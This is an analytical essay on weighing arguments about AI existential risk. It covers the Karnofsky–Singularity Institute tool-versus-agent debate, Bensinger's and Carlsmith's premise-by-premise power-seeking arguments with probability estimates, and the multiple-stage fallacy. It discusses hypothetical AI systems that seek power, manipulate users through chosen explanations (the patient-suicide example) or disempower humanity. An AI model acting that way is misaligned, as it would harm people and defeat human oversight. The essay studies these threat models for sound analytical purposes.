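These numbers only weakly support the idea that commercial interest makes people dismissive. University researchers were nearly as sceptical as people in industry, though many have less money at stake. Industry respondents were also the least likely to agree that safety work slows progress and wastes time, and slightly less likely than academics to think that people can always switch off a badly behaved AI. The big gap was between the safety researchers and everyone else. Safety researchers have an interest too, since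 their jobs depend on other people taking the risk seriously. Beliefs can also determine careers, since someone who finds the case convincing is more likely to work on AI safety. The groups were very small, with at most about ten safety researchers and eighteen people in industry, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

Field prefers another explanation: many sceptics have not encountered the arguments. Of the experts he surveyed, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and people less familiar with it were more inclined to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Even this link may not show that the arguments persuade people, because those who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

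A personal stake can affect people's judgement even when they are honest. Yudkowsky describes experiments in which telling people about a technology's benefits made them think it less risky, although the information had no bearing on the risks. He says he made this mistake himself. He expected more good from AI than from any other technology, and at first it gave him "not the least anxiety". Someone who spends every day on useful applications of AI could easily underestimate its risks in the same way, and someone who loathes AI companies could easily overestimate them. *When Beliefs Yield* attributes part of people's resistance to persuasion to their wish to protect their identity, which may affect both safety researchers and AI enthusiasts.

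### Why a charge of bias can't settle the question

Both sides make these accusations. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the arguments about AI that guests made on a popular interview podcast. Six guests who were pessimistic about existential risk argued that denial, complacency or self-censorship was delaying safety work. On the optimistic side, two guests attributed the fear to a century of fiction about robots. Another argument traced it to clever men's anxiety about losing their status as the cleverest, and another compared it to a new religion.

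Any of these explanations could be correct whether or not AI is dangerous. A man might fear AI because it threatens his status, and AI might still be dangerous. Someone who rejects a belief because of where it came from commits the genetic fallacy. If a person would have believed in the danger whether or not it was real, their belief isn't evidence for or against it. An outsider should then judge the danger as they would have without hearing that person's opinion.

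Motives matter more when an outsider has to take someone's word. If an engineer reports that a system passed a safety test, and nobody else can see the results, the engineer's shares in the company are a good reason for caution. If the engineer instead publishes an argument and readers can inspect every step, the shares may be a reason to check it more carefully, but they don't affect whether the steps are valid.

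Koçak and colleagues compared opposing arguments about existential risk made on a podcast. They traced about two-thirds of the underlying disagreements to forecasts or to claims about what causes what, such as whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. They did not judge who was right. People can investigate these questions, but studying the personalities of those who disagree won't show how fast AI will improve.

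Yudkowsky gives the same warning at the end of his catalogue of biases. He advises anyone who suspects an opponent of a psychological error to first show where the opponent has the facts wrong. If there are no factual errors, he asks, why does the psychology matter? He adds that learning about biases can leave people worse off because it gives them one more thing to accuse their opponents of.

He thinks the charge of conjunction fallacy is harder to abuse than most such charges, because a critic who makes it will naturally go on to list the details that make the story improbable, and a defender can then answer each one. A charge of status anxiety gives the defender no such details to answer.

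## Asking for an answer to a clear objection: GiveWell and the Singularity Institute

An objection to one particular premise gives the defenders of an argument something definite to answer. If they have a good answer that never reached the text, the text was at fault. If even the best-informed of them have none, the argument probably is. An outsider can try to find out in five steps:

1. State one objection narrowly enough for a reply to succeed or fail. "This is all speculation" is too broad. "You assume that AI will act on its own, and you give no reason" is narrow enough.
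2. Look for a reply in the published case, including anything the defenders recommend.
3. Put the objection to the best-informed defenders, and ask informed people who don't share their view whether it rests on a misunderstanding.
4. Ask for an answer that the defenders will stand behind in public.
5. Check whether the answer shows that the objection is mistaken, or that the argument can do without the disputed premise.

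If defenders can't settle on an answer, or change it when pressed, the argument is underspecified.

Holden Karnofsky did something very like this in 2011 and 2012. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that worked on making future AI safe and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend it and wrote that its argument seemed "both wrong and poorly argued". Both sides published most of their exchange. Four years later Karnofsky changed his mind and explained why, so we can see how well the test worked.

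### How he reached his verdict

As Karnofsky summarised it, the institute's argument was much like the one Grace later outlined, but more specific. The AI might arrive within 20 to 100 years and would probably have a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome. Its builders would have to make that function "Friendly", meaning reasonably in harmony with what humans want, so somebody had to develop a theory of Friendliness in advance.

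He first met these ideas in 2007, according to *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a long account he wrote in 2016 for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell. The argument seemed to him to skip important steps, but he gave this opinion very little weight because he thought his own poor understanding could easily be the reason.

In 2011 he began to discuss it at length with the institute's supporters, and with non-supporters who he believed understood the issues. One supporter was Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype. Their exchange started with a call and continued by email for six weeks, and they later made it public in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

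Karnofsky also read what people told him to read, including most of Yudkowsky's very long series of essays on rationality, and followed up the references. People had recommended a paper by Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, and Anna Salamon as the clearest statement of the basics. Muehlhauser and Salamon briefly mentioned an AI that only answers questions and cited another paper on its dangers. Karnofsky looked up that paper and found such an AI treated as an agent trapped in a box. Supporters also often sent him to a paper by Steve Omohundro, who had defined AI as something with goals, which was the premise Karnofsky disputed.

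He did all this before concluding that some supporters had been wrong to call his objections "layman's misunderstandings" and that the institute had published no clear answer to them.

### The three objections

Karnofsky thought that even a "Friendly" AI would be extremely dangerous. Even if the institute built one and had 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people check a formal argument that it was safe, he put the chance of disaster above 90% if anyone switched it on, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where researchers prove a scheme secure and then find a mistake in the proof or in their definition of "secure". He admitted he had no tight argument for the 90% figure.

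His best-known objection was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user can ask for another or ignore it. Both kinds of AI start with the same calculation:

- **Tool:** work out which action A would maximise some quantity P, given the data D; then show A to the user, with its likely consequences and the alternatives.
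- **Agent:** work out which action A would maximise P, given D; then do A.

Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) gives an example of why this might matter. An AI asked to prevent human suffering might come up with one plan to kill everybody and another to cure all diseases. If it is a tool, people can read both plans before anything happens. Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software either worked as a tool or easily could, and that this "ought to be our default picture" of very advanced AI. Such a tool might even help people design a safe agent. He found almost nothing from the institute on why AI would have to be an agent.

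He also objected that the institute's scenario depended on more assumptions than it seemed to. It required a sudden jump to general AI, before specialised AI had changed the world or improved people's understanding enough to make the existing theory useless. It also required intelligence and Friendliness to be separate, whereas programmers judged how intelligent Apple's assistant Siri was by how helpful it was. Karnofsky thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant, unimportant or nonsensical. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, had said something similar on the call with Tallinn. He found the ideas so vague that they most likely wouldn't apply to what actually happened.

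Karnofsky mentioned other doubts, such as whether AI would become as powerful as the institute expected, and whether a hostile AI would attack people or negotiate with them. He thought people had already discussed these a fair amount, and he would have found the institute's case strong if they had been the only objections. His complaint about the other three is more credible because he was evidently willing to accept that some questions had answers.

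### "Wrong" and "too vague"

Karnofsky did not claim to have refuted the institute's arguments, which he called "too vague for such a rebuttal to be possible". There were many possible replies to his objections, and he couldn't tell which the institute would defend. In effect he was calling the argument underspecified, and it is hard to call an argument both underspecified and wrong. He could still have thought the conclusion unlikely on every reading, and his two figures of 90% suggest that he did. But those figures were mostly intuition, so the institute had little to reply to.

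He promised to read up to 50,000 words of reply, provided that the institute's executive director or a majority of its board endorsed them and cleared them for publication. He didn't promise to read comments from the public, because anyone could write one in a few minutes. A bad official reply would lower his opinion of the institute, so its staff had a reason to pick their best answer. Without a rule like this, an outsider who gets a poor answer can't tell whether a better one exists.

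### What he made of the organisation

Karnofsky also assessed the people running the institute. He thought they had few impressive achievements and an unjustified belief in their own rationality. A thief had taken $118,803 from the institute in a year when its budget was $541,080. This was a good reason for donors to hesitate, but it has no bearing on whether AI will work as a tool.

Endorsements had more influence on his view of the argument. Supporters had named the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as backers, but Karnofsky could find no public statement in which either agreed with the institute's specific claims. He thought claims this important, if well argued, should have won more impressive support. In the Open Philanthropy account, he recalled taking the lack of such support as a strong sign that the relevant experts had some very good argument against the institute's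 work. His best guess was that this argument concerned tools and agents.

The tool objection would explain why experts had not endorsed the Singularity Institute, and the missing endorsements suggested in turn that the objection was a good one. Karnofsky should therefore not have treated the two as independent evidence. He also had little direct evidence of what these experts thought, and much of his confidence depended on a guess about their views that he later found to be wrong.

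### The institute's replies

Muehlhauser had read a draft, and Karnofsky included his response at the top of the published post. Muehlhauser generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". He put the tool objection in the second group. Karnofsky counted the response strongly in the institute's favour because it meant the institute might fix the problems. The response also confirmed that the published case lacked a clear answer to the tool objection. It did not show that a good answer existed, and the head of an organisation would naturally rather admit to unclear writing than to a false premise.

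Yudkowsky (2012) answered in June with *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He argued that building a safe tool would take almost the same skills as building a safe agent, since both need an accurate model of the world and of the person using them. He also listed well-known researchers who had proposed quite different solutions, to show that the institute had not been negligent in failing to discuss this one. He wrote that the world needed full-time specialists to compare such designs, and that the institute existed to employ them.

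Yudkowsky's most substantial argument was that a tool would be dangerous too. Karnofsky had sketched a program that checks every possible action and reports the best. Yudkowsky replied that no program could check them all, so it would have to search for a good plan by methods of its own, and people might not understand the result. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible moves. The designers could have the program choose explanations that people will understand, but the program would then be choosing its words for their effect on the reader. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that death is certain. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

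Karnofsky answered in the comments with a test case, describing how to use AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent, as a tool. The program would work out the best course of action, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, all by fixed procedures that did not themselves maximise anything. People would adjust the program until the plan looked safe, then carry it out by other means.

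Yudkowsky said that AIXI could pursue goals only about its own sensory data, so nobody could ask it for a result in the outside world. He also doubted that a fixed procedure could describe a plan's effects, because there are countless effects and the program would have to know which ones people care about. Otherwise, it might propose to free up computer storage without mentioning that this would delete everyone's music. Karnofsky pointed out that Google Maps also works from limited data, in ways he couldn't follow, and still shows him a route he understands. Yudkowsky distrusted such analogies, because everyone has a favourite one. His own example was the program that won a million-dollar prize for predicting which films Netflix customers would like. It combined 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be much harder to work out why it recommended a film. Karnofsky guessed that its developers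 had good ways of finding out. He said he was still "not clear on the specifics" of how advanced AI would differ from ordinary software, or why the difference was a reason to prove it safe before running it.

In July, Muehlhauser replied to the rest of the post. He was glad Karnofsky agreed that Friendly AI was very difficult, as the institute had said for years, but argued that this objection mattered only if tools offered a safer route. Karnofsky disagreed, because there might be other, undiscovered safe approaches. On the chain of assumptions, Muehlhauser said the case required no sudden jump, only that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they would not necessarily do what people want, and that research begun now could improve the odds.

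### Did the tool reply remove the objection?

Karnofsky's tool objection combined several claims, and Yudkowsky's reply was more successful against some of them than others.

| Karnofsky's claim | Yudkowsky's reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Software normally works as a tool, so advanced AI probably will | Much software acts without asking, such as a car's fuel control or a share-trading program | Weakens the claim, but gives no positive reason to expect agents |
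| A tool would be far safer than an agent | People may not understand its plans, and explanations chosen for their effect can manipulate people | Shows a real danger, but not that it is as great as an agent's |
| A tool would make work on Friendliness unnecessary | The same specialists would be needed for either | Succeeds only if the institute's work is broader than Karnofsky had thought |
| The institute had not explained why AI would be an agent | Tools were only one of many proposals | Excuses the gap without filling it |

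Yudkowsky did more than restate his position, because his argument about explanations was new to the debate and Karnofsky had no complete answer to it. But he did not answer Karnofsky's main question, which was why AI should be expected to work as an agent. His call for specialists was closer to restatement, because the dispute was about whether this institute's specialists were worth funding.

Muehlhauser came nearer to an answer when he wrote that people will want to build agents because agents are powerful. Even if six careful teams build only tools, a seventh might build an agent. Karnofsky had addressed a version of this argument in his original post. He had argued that anyone reckless enough to release a powerful agent would be unlikely to apply a theory of Friendliness, so the sensible response would be security measures against reckless people. Nobody at the institute fully answered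 this.

Karnofsky also noticed that several replies worked best if the institute's mission was to reduce the risks of AI in general, rather than to build a Friendly AI or develop the theory for one. He accepted that his criticisms had less force against the broad mission, but he did not change his recommendation. He wrote that an organisation with such broad aims would need a more impressive record, because donors had less to check it against.

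### Why he changed his mind

By 2016 Karnofsky considered AI risk an outstanding cause for a funder. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* presents his case for giving it a large share of senior staff time that year, and calls doing so "a risk worth taking". He gave several reasons in the Open Philanthropy account, but a better answer from the institute was not the main one.

Most importantly, the experts' hidden counterargument did not seem to exist. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met more people who worked in AI and learned that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and had no particular reasons to dismiss it. He skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before it was published in 2014. He thought its message was very similar to the institute's, though stated more clearly and carefully, and he expected AI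 researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, the book got a good deal of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a problem. The published criticisms did not impress Karnofsky. None of the AI researchers he saw responding used his distinction between tools and agents, which made him doubt that it had ever explained their silence.

Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that no field could claim to be "the locus of relevant expertise" on the subject. He had been waiting for experts to judge the case for AI risk, but they had never considered it.

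He also had technical reasons. Researchers were making rapid progress with deep learning, which trains large networks on examples, and with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. It seemed that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. Both methods made it very hard to see how a program reached its answers. Karnofsky had known in 2012 that agents might prove easier to build than tools and that programs might be hard to interpret, but had thought both unlikely. Yudkowsky had correctly warned him at the time that neural networks were hard to interpret, but Karnofsky was persuaded only when he saw what researchers were building.

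He had also come to think better of MIRI's management and of the effective altruism community, a movement of people trying to do as much good as they can. Many of its members worried about AI. He admitted that changes in his social circle had influenced him too, though he thought only slightly.

Karnofsky later wrote that he had understood the argument's basic logic in 2012, had discussed it at length with its defenders, and had changed his mind mainly because of new observations. People can misjudge their own reasons for changing their minds, but the record supports his claim that he understood the argument. His summary of it was fair, and the institute's replies corrected little except his account of the scope of its work. He also still seems right that the institute had published no clear answer. His mistake was to infer from experts' silence that someone else had a decisive objection.

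### The objections in 2026

Karnofsky's prediction about tools looked quite good for several years. In 2023, when *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* compared it with the replies, the leading AI systems mostly answered questions and then stopped. One reader thought both sides had been wrong, because AI had become more general than Karnofsky's side expected but showed surprisingly little tendency to act on its own.

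In 2011, Tallinn wrote that it would be easy to turn a tool into an agent by connecting it to a "master" program that repeatedly queried it for what to do next and then did it. Karnofsky told Tallinn that connecting Google Maps to a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". By 2026, AI systems commonly work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. Many work much as Tallinn described, with a program that queries a language model for the next step, carries it out and returns the result to the model. Developers also train models specifically for such work.

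Tallinn had also suggested that competition would push people to cut the time their AI spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed that this pressure would exist but did not think it was very relevant. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* later developed the economic argument in full, claiming that agents would be more intelligent, efficient and valuable than tools. This answers Karnofsky's question much more directly than the institute's official reply. Events have largely supported the claim about commercial value, but they do not show that agents will turn against people.

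The institute's picture of AI has not held up well either. Developers train today's agents on huge amounts of text and then reward them for useful behaviour, instead of writing a utility function that scores every outcome. They often can't say exactly what the agents have learned to aim for. The mathematical theory of Friendliness that the institute wanted played little part in this. Karnofsky was right to doubt that theory, but he was wrong about how AI would be built. In 2011 he thought programmers would first have to understand general intelligence and write it as an algorithm, because a machine would need a perfect simulation of the world to learn it by trial and error.

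His objection to switching on an untested "Friendly" AI applies less directly to companies that release a series of models and correct faults as they find them. It would apply again to a future system so powerful that nobody could correct its first serious failure. Defenders of the AI risk case worry about such a system, so the objection now supports their case as much as it counts against the institute's old plan.

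As for the chain of assumptions, Karnofsky has so far been right that AI would improve through many successive models rather than in one overnight jump, though a jump could still come later. His forecast that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would stop mattering has held up less well. The terms have gone out of use, but many researchers now study whether AI systems pursue what people want, and Karnofsky himself was funding such work within a few years.

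### Where the test breaks

Good answers may exist in places where an outsider is unlikely to look. Tallinn's remarks about competition were in a long email exchange, and Branwen, who was outside the institute, wrote his essay later. When Karnofsky asked for examples of existing software that developers had to prove safe before running it, a commenter suggested cryptographic code and the space shuttle's navigation system. Muehlhauser explained that the institute lacked the resources to write up hundreds of arguments, and that even Bostrom's forthcoming book would barely touch on what researchers had worked out in conversation. He may have been right, but an outsider can't give much credit to answers that nobody has written down. Relying on an official reply makes the search manageable, though the outsider might miss the best answer.

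Defenders may also invent an answer after hearing the objection. When Karnofsky described a powerful predictor that never rewrote its own code, Tallinn thanked him for a scenario he "hadn't even considered". The next day he wrote, "ah, i figured out the answer!" His answer included the master program, which turned out to be an important idea, so a new answer can still be a good one. But if defenders were already confident before they had the answer, their confidence came from something else, and the outsider should ask what. Tallinn supported the institute but wasn't one of its researchers, so his surprise doesn't show that the researchers had never considered the scenario. Yudkowsky had written about a similar idea years earlier, though Karnofsky found the passage vague.

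Defenders sometimes answer a different objection from the one raised. Yudkowsky called Karnofsky's tool a "planning Oracle", and commenters argued over whether it was the same thing. In the example of the sick patient, the program chooses its words for their effect. Karnofsky had specified a fixed display, which would not do this, so the example applies to his design only if a fixed display would be useless for complicated plans. Yudkowsky argued that it might be, but a reader who skipped that step could think he had either refuted Karnofsky or ignored him. An outsider can reduce this risk by asking the defenders to restate the objection before they answer it.

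Even a relevant answer is of little use to someone who can't judge it. One reader of the exchange felt "like an independent everyman watching a political debate", and his opinion shifted with each plausible point. Another said he had to give weight to presentation and style because he lacked the technical background.

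## Rewriting the case as numbered premises

A reader whose opinion shifts with each plausible point can examine one side's argument more slowly by rewriting it as numbered premises and a conclusion, which philosophers call a reconstruction. A reader who vaguely senses that something is missing can then locate the gap between two particular lines and ask the argument's defenders to fill it.

### How to reconstruct an argument

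One of the comments on *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* contains an argument short enough to practise on. The commenter takes for granted that people will build AI with superhuman scientific ability in the next few decades. This AI won't have values friendly to humans, the commenter argues, because nobody knows how to give the current kind of AI any particular set of values. An outsider could reconstruct this in five steps:

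1. List the stated premises and the conclusion. The premise is that nobody knows how to give an AI particular values. The conclusion is that powerful AI will have unfriendly ones.
2. Look for gaps, by asking whether the premises could be true and the conclusion false. Here they could. Someone who can't aim a dart may still hit the board if the board is big enough.
3. Add the weakest premise that closes each gap. "Nothing good ever happens by accident" would do it, but it is plainly false and the commenter doesn't need it. A more modest candidate is that most of the values training could produce are unfriendly, and that training doesn't favour the friendly ones.
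4. Ask the authors whether they accept the added premise.
5. Test each premise separately, including the added ones.

In the third step, the weakest premise that would make the argument valid is always "if the stated premises are true, then so is the conclusion". That premise fills any gap without explaining why the conclusion follows, so the outsider should look for the weakest premise that does explain it.

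If the authors accept the added premise and can defend it, the argument was badly explained. The argument itself is flawed if every premise that would close the gap is false or unsupported. If one defender accepts a premise that another rejects, they are defending two different arguments, or one that nobody has fully specified. In this case, another reader objected that the commenter had skipped nearly all of the argument, including the assumptions that "human values" is a coherent idea and that an AI will be driven by values at all.

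The principle of charity is the rule that a reader should interpret an argument in its most reasonable form. Without it, an outsider could dismiss almost any argument written in ordinary prose, since people rarely state every premise. But a reader who adds too many premises is judging a new argument, whose strengths or flaws shouldn't be attributed to the original.

Even careful readers can replace an argument's definitions with their own. Nate Soares of MIRI did this in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, his review of a report by Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy. Soares explained that his idea of an AI worth worrying about didn't quite match Carlsmith's definition, and that he would use his own. He admitted that this might explain some of their apparent disagreement.

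Checking a paraphrase with the author helps, but it doesn't catch every misreading. Max Harms, another MIRI researcher, was rebutting an estimate of the risk by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. He paraphrased the blogger's five steps, and the blogger agreed that the paraphrase was accurate. One step concerned reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Harms argued that RLHF was too narrow to make AI safe. Another reader then pointed out that the blogger had probably been using the term for today's alignment methods in general, and Harms added a note that much of his section might therefore fail as a rebuttal.

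### Chalmers asks for the premises

In 2023, the philosopher David Chalmers asked on Twitter for a canonical source for the argument that AI will ruin humanity, preferably one with explicit premises and a conclusion. According to *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers* (Erhardt, 2023), Yudkowsky answered with lists of relevant considerations, and Chalmers replied that he could see the considerations but no central chain of reasoning. Erhardt thought the two had partly talked past each other.

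MIRI's Rob Bensinger (2023) gave Chalmers two answers in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*. One was that people's actual reasons for expecting disaster are not "a crisp deductive argument" but many pieces of evidence, whose importance varies from person to person. This fairly describes how people form most of their beliefs, but someone can still write out such a case by listing the evidence and how strongly each item counts. Without such a list, an outsider has to choose whose version of the case to judge.

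Bensinger also supplied an argument, "just for the sake of organizing discussion". It concerns AI that can reason about the hard sciences about as well as people can. In shortened form:

1. Unless researchers make breakthroughs in alignment, such an AI will want to kill all humans if it can, provided that it understands its situation and doesn't value human survival for its own sake.
2. Without those breakthroughs, it won't value human survival for its own sake.
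3. Without breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination, developers will soon make such systems powerful enough to understand their situation and kill everybody.
4. If breakthroughs are very unlikely to come in time, then given the first three premises, such AI will very likely kill everybody soon after its invention.
5. Breakthroughs are very unlikely to come in time.

The conclusion follows, but mainly because the fourth premise is close to the all-purpose gap-filler described above. Bensinger presents the first three only as "strong defaults", and notes that a critic could accept all three and still doubt that they add up to "very likely". If each had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before, the chance that all three hold would be 51%. He suggests that he could define a strong default as one strong enough to make the fourth premise true. This would save that premise but make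 the first three harder to defend.

He also says that his last premise is stronger than the conclusion requires, because a breakthrough might not be enough to prevent disaster. A critic could therefore refute the premise by pointing to a real breakthrough, without refuting the conclusion. Choosing the weakest premise that still supports the conclusion avoids this problem.

Writing the argument out made its weak points easier to find. One reader asked whether "about as well as people" meant an average person, a leading scientist or all of humanity combined. Bensinger suggested roughly the top 5% of Americans with doctorates in science or engineering. Another reader objected to the first premise, arguing that an AI indifferent to people would still need them to keep its power stations running, so it would want to kill them only if it could replace everything they do for it. Others doubted that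 thinking alone could give an AI such a lead, because inventing working machines takes a lot of trial and error.

Bensinger broke the first three premises into ten smaller claims and looked for a published defence of each. He knew of no good source for MIRI's view of why such AI would pursue goals, no canonical account of why it would be very powerful and no central defence of the fifth premise. Instead he listed dozens of essays, talks and conversations. The case was therefore poorly communicated in the sense used here, because its premises were scattered across many texts. Bensinger published his version without waiting for his colleagues to endorse it, so it is unclear whether they relied on the same premises.

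Bentham's Bulldog made the opposite diagnosis in his 2025 essay "The basic case for doom", arguing that Yudkowsky's parables, philosophical asides and complex metaphors obscure an argument with only four steps. He gave each step a probability: that people will build superintelligent AI (50% within a decade), that it will act like an agent with long-term goals (60%), that nobody will manage to give it the goals people want it to have (30%), and that an agent like that will kill everybody or do something about as bad (70%). These multiply to about 6%.

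He was right that the argument fits in a paragraph, so some of the difficulty was in the writing. Yet readers still asked whether "superintelligent" meant 10% or a hundred times cleverer than a human, and whether the long-term goals were the AI's own or ones people had given it. And the short version's own author concluded from it that the risk was 6%, whereas Yudkowsky is close to certain of disaster. The quality of the writing can't explain that difference. Defending near-certainty requires premises that the four steps leave out.

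### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did what Chalmers later asked for, and at much greater length. He reconstructed what he saw as the core of other people's arguments without relying on several of their assumptions, namely that AI would improve itself rapidly, that a single project would dominate the world, and that AI would maximise a utility function. He saw some drift in the case for AI risk over the years but, unlike some others, thought the basic idea had stayed the same: very capable agents with bad objectives would have reasons to take power from humans.

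Each of his premises assumes that the earlier ones are true, and all of them concern the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, business strategy or persuasion, and that makes plans and understands how having power would help them.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use such systems.
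3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so, but look attractive enough to use.
4. Some will seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This will grow until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The third premise shows how much a reconstruction depends on exact wording. Carlsmith expected it to be very difficult to build an AI that would never seek power under any circumstances. But developers only need one that behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets, and he was much less sure how hard that would be. He gave the premise 40%. For the six together:

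65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%

He asked readers to hold these numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for each premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his main estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He also pointed out that the product was a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises was false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

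*Alignment report reviewer questions*, the instructions for outside reviewers, explained that even rough probabilities were preferable to words like "plausible" or "significant risk". Two people can agree that a risk is significant while one means 1% and the other 50%.

Of the twelve reviewers who answered, seven gave a lower overall figure than Carlsmith's 5% and five gave a higher one. The lowest was 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, and the highest was more than 77%, from Soares. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same questions to superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions. Carlsmith reported their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table compares Carlsmith's figures with those of the superforecasters, Thorstad, and Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who was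 among the most worried reviewers.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are feasible | 65% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 75% | 0.1% |
| 4. A trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 30% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% |
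| 6. This is a catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.2% | 44% | 0.00002% |
| Overall estimate given | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.00002% |

The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that powerful AI was coming and that it would be hard to make safe. They gave each of the first three premises a higher probability than he did, and put the chance of all three at 42%, twice his 21%. But they expected people to contain the damage, and their figures imply a chance about 50 times lower than his for the last three premises together. Repeating the evidence that AI is advancing quickly would therefore do little to change their minds. A defender of the argument would have to show why people could not recover from a trillion-dollar disaster.

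Part of the gap is about ethics rather than AI. Carlsmith regarded the sixth premise as substantially an ethical question, and saw less reason to defer to forecasters about it. Two of the reviewers also had doubts about this premise. Leopold Aschenbrenner thought uncorrected AI systems might have values that were only slightly wrong, or even better than human ones. Christian Tarsney thought humans might have been wrong not to hand over power to AI in the first place.

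Thorstad thought powerful AI about as likely as Kokotajlo did, but he gave the third premise 0.1%, compared with Kokotajlo's 75%. He wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence, and his later paper *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to mathematical results that others had offered to support the claim that AI would seek power. Numbered premises let researchers divide up the work in this way. Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) likewise matches its own claims to Carlsmith's premises and examines the evidence for some of them.

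Numbering the premises did not prevent misunderstandings. One anonymous reviewer gave the last premise a probability far below 0.1%, possibly because of a misreading. A superforecaster gave two sets of answers, one for each of two meanings of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged them. As a group, the superforecasters put an 80% chance on Carlsmith's powerful planning systems by 2070, but only 40% on AGI by then. The definitions differ, so both figures could be right, but Carlsmith questioned whether the difference justified such a large gap.

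### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

Soares thought the six-part structure had itself pushed Carlsmith's estimate down. This objection comes from Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, which is about an election forecast. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and put his overall chance at 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

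Yudkowsky identified three mistakes that people make when they multiply the probabilities of stages. They don't revise their estimates enough when they imagine that the early stages have happened. They forget that there may be other routes to the same result. And they avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. *Multiple stage fallacy* criticizes Silver more carefully, arguing that his low starting estimate may have been reasonable but that he was wrong to assume Trump would still have even odds after winning four times.

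An example with invented numbers shows how large the first mistake can be. Suppose three safeguards stand between a dangerous AI and disaster. If the world is competent, each safeguard has a 10% chance of failing, and if it is incompetent, each has a 90% chance. The two kinds of world are equally likely, so each safeguard, considered alone, has a 50% chance of failing. Multiplying those chances gives 12.5% for all three. But if the first safeguard fails, the world is probably incompetent, so the chance that the second fails rises to 82%. If both fail, the chance that the third fails is 89%. The correct answer is therefore 50% × 82% × 89%, or about 36.5%.

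Multiplying the probabilities is sound if each one assumes the earlier premises are true, as Carlsmith asked. Soares worried that people who want to seem reasonable will still stay near 50% for each premise. At 50% each, two premises give 25%, three give 12.5% and six give 1.6%. He found it suspicious that Carlsmith's 5% fell between the results for three and six premises, since Carlsmith had also set out a three-premise version.

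Some of the people who answered show signs of this bias. Soares gave 77% for the three premises and then 69% for the six, although he was on guard against the fallacy. Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65%, but his figures multiply to 44%. The superforecasters gave 1% overall, five times what their figures imply. That comparison is rough, because multiplying the group's medians doesn't give the median of its members' products. Carlsmith's own three-premise version came out at about 5% again, but he had deliberately made his numbers consistent, so the match doesn't show that he was free of the bias.

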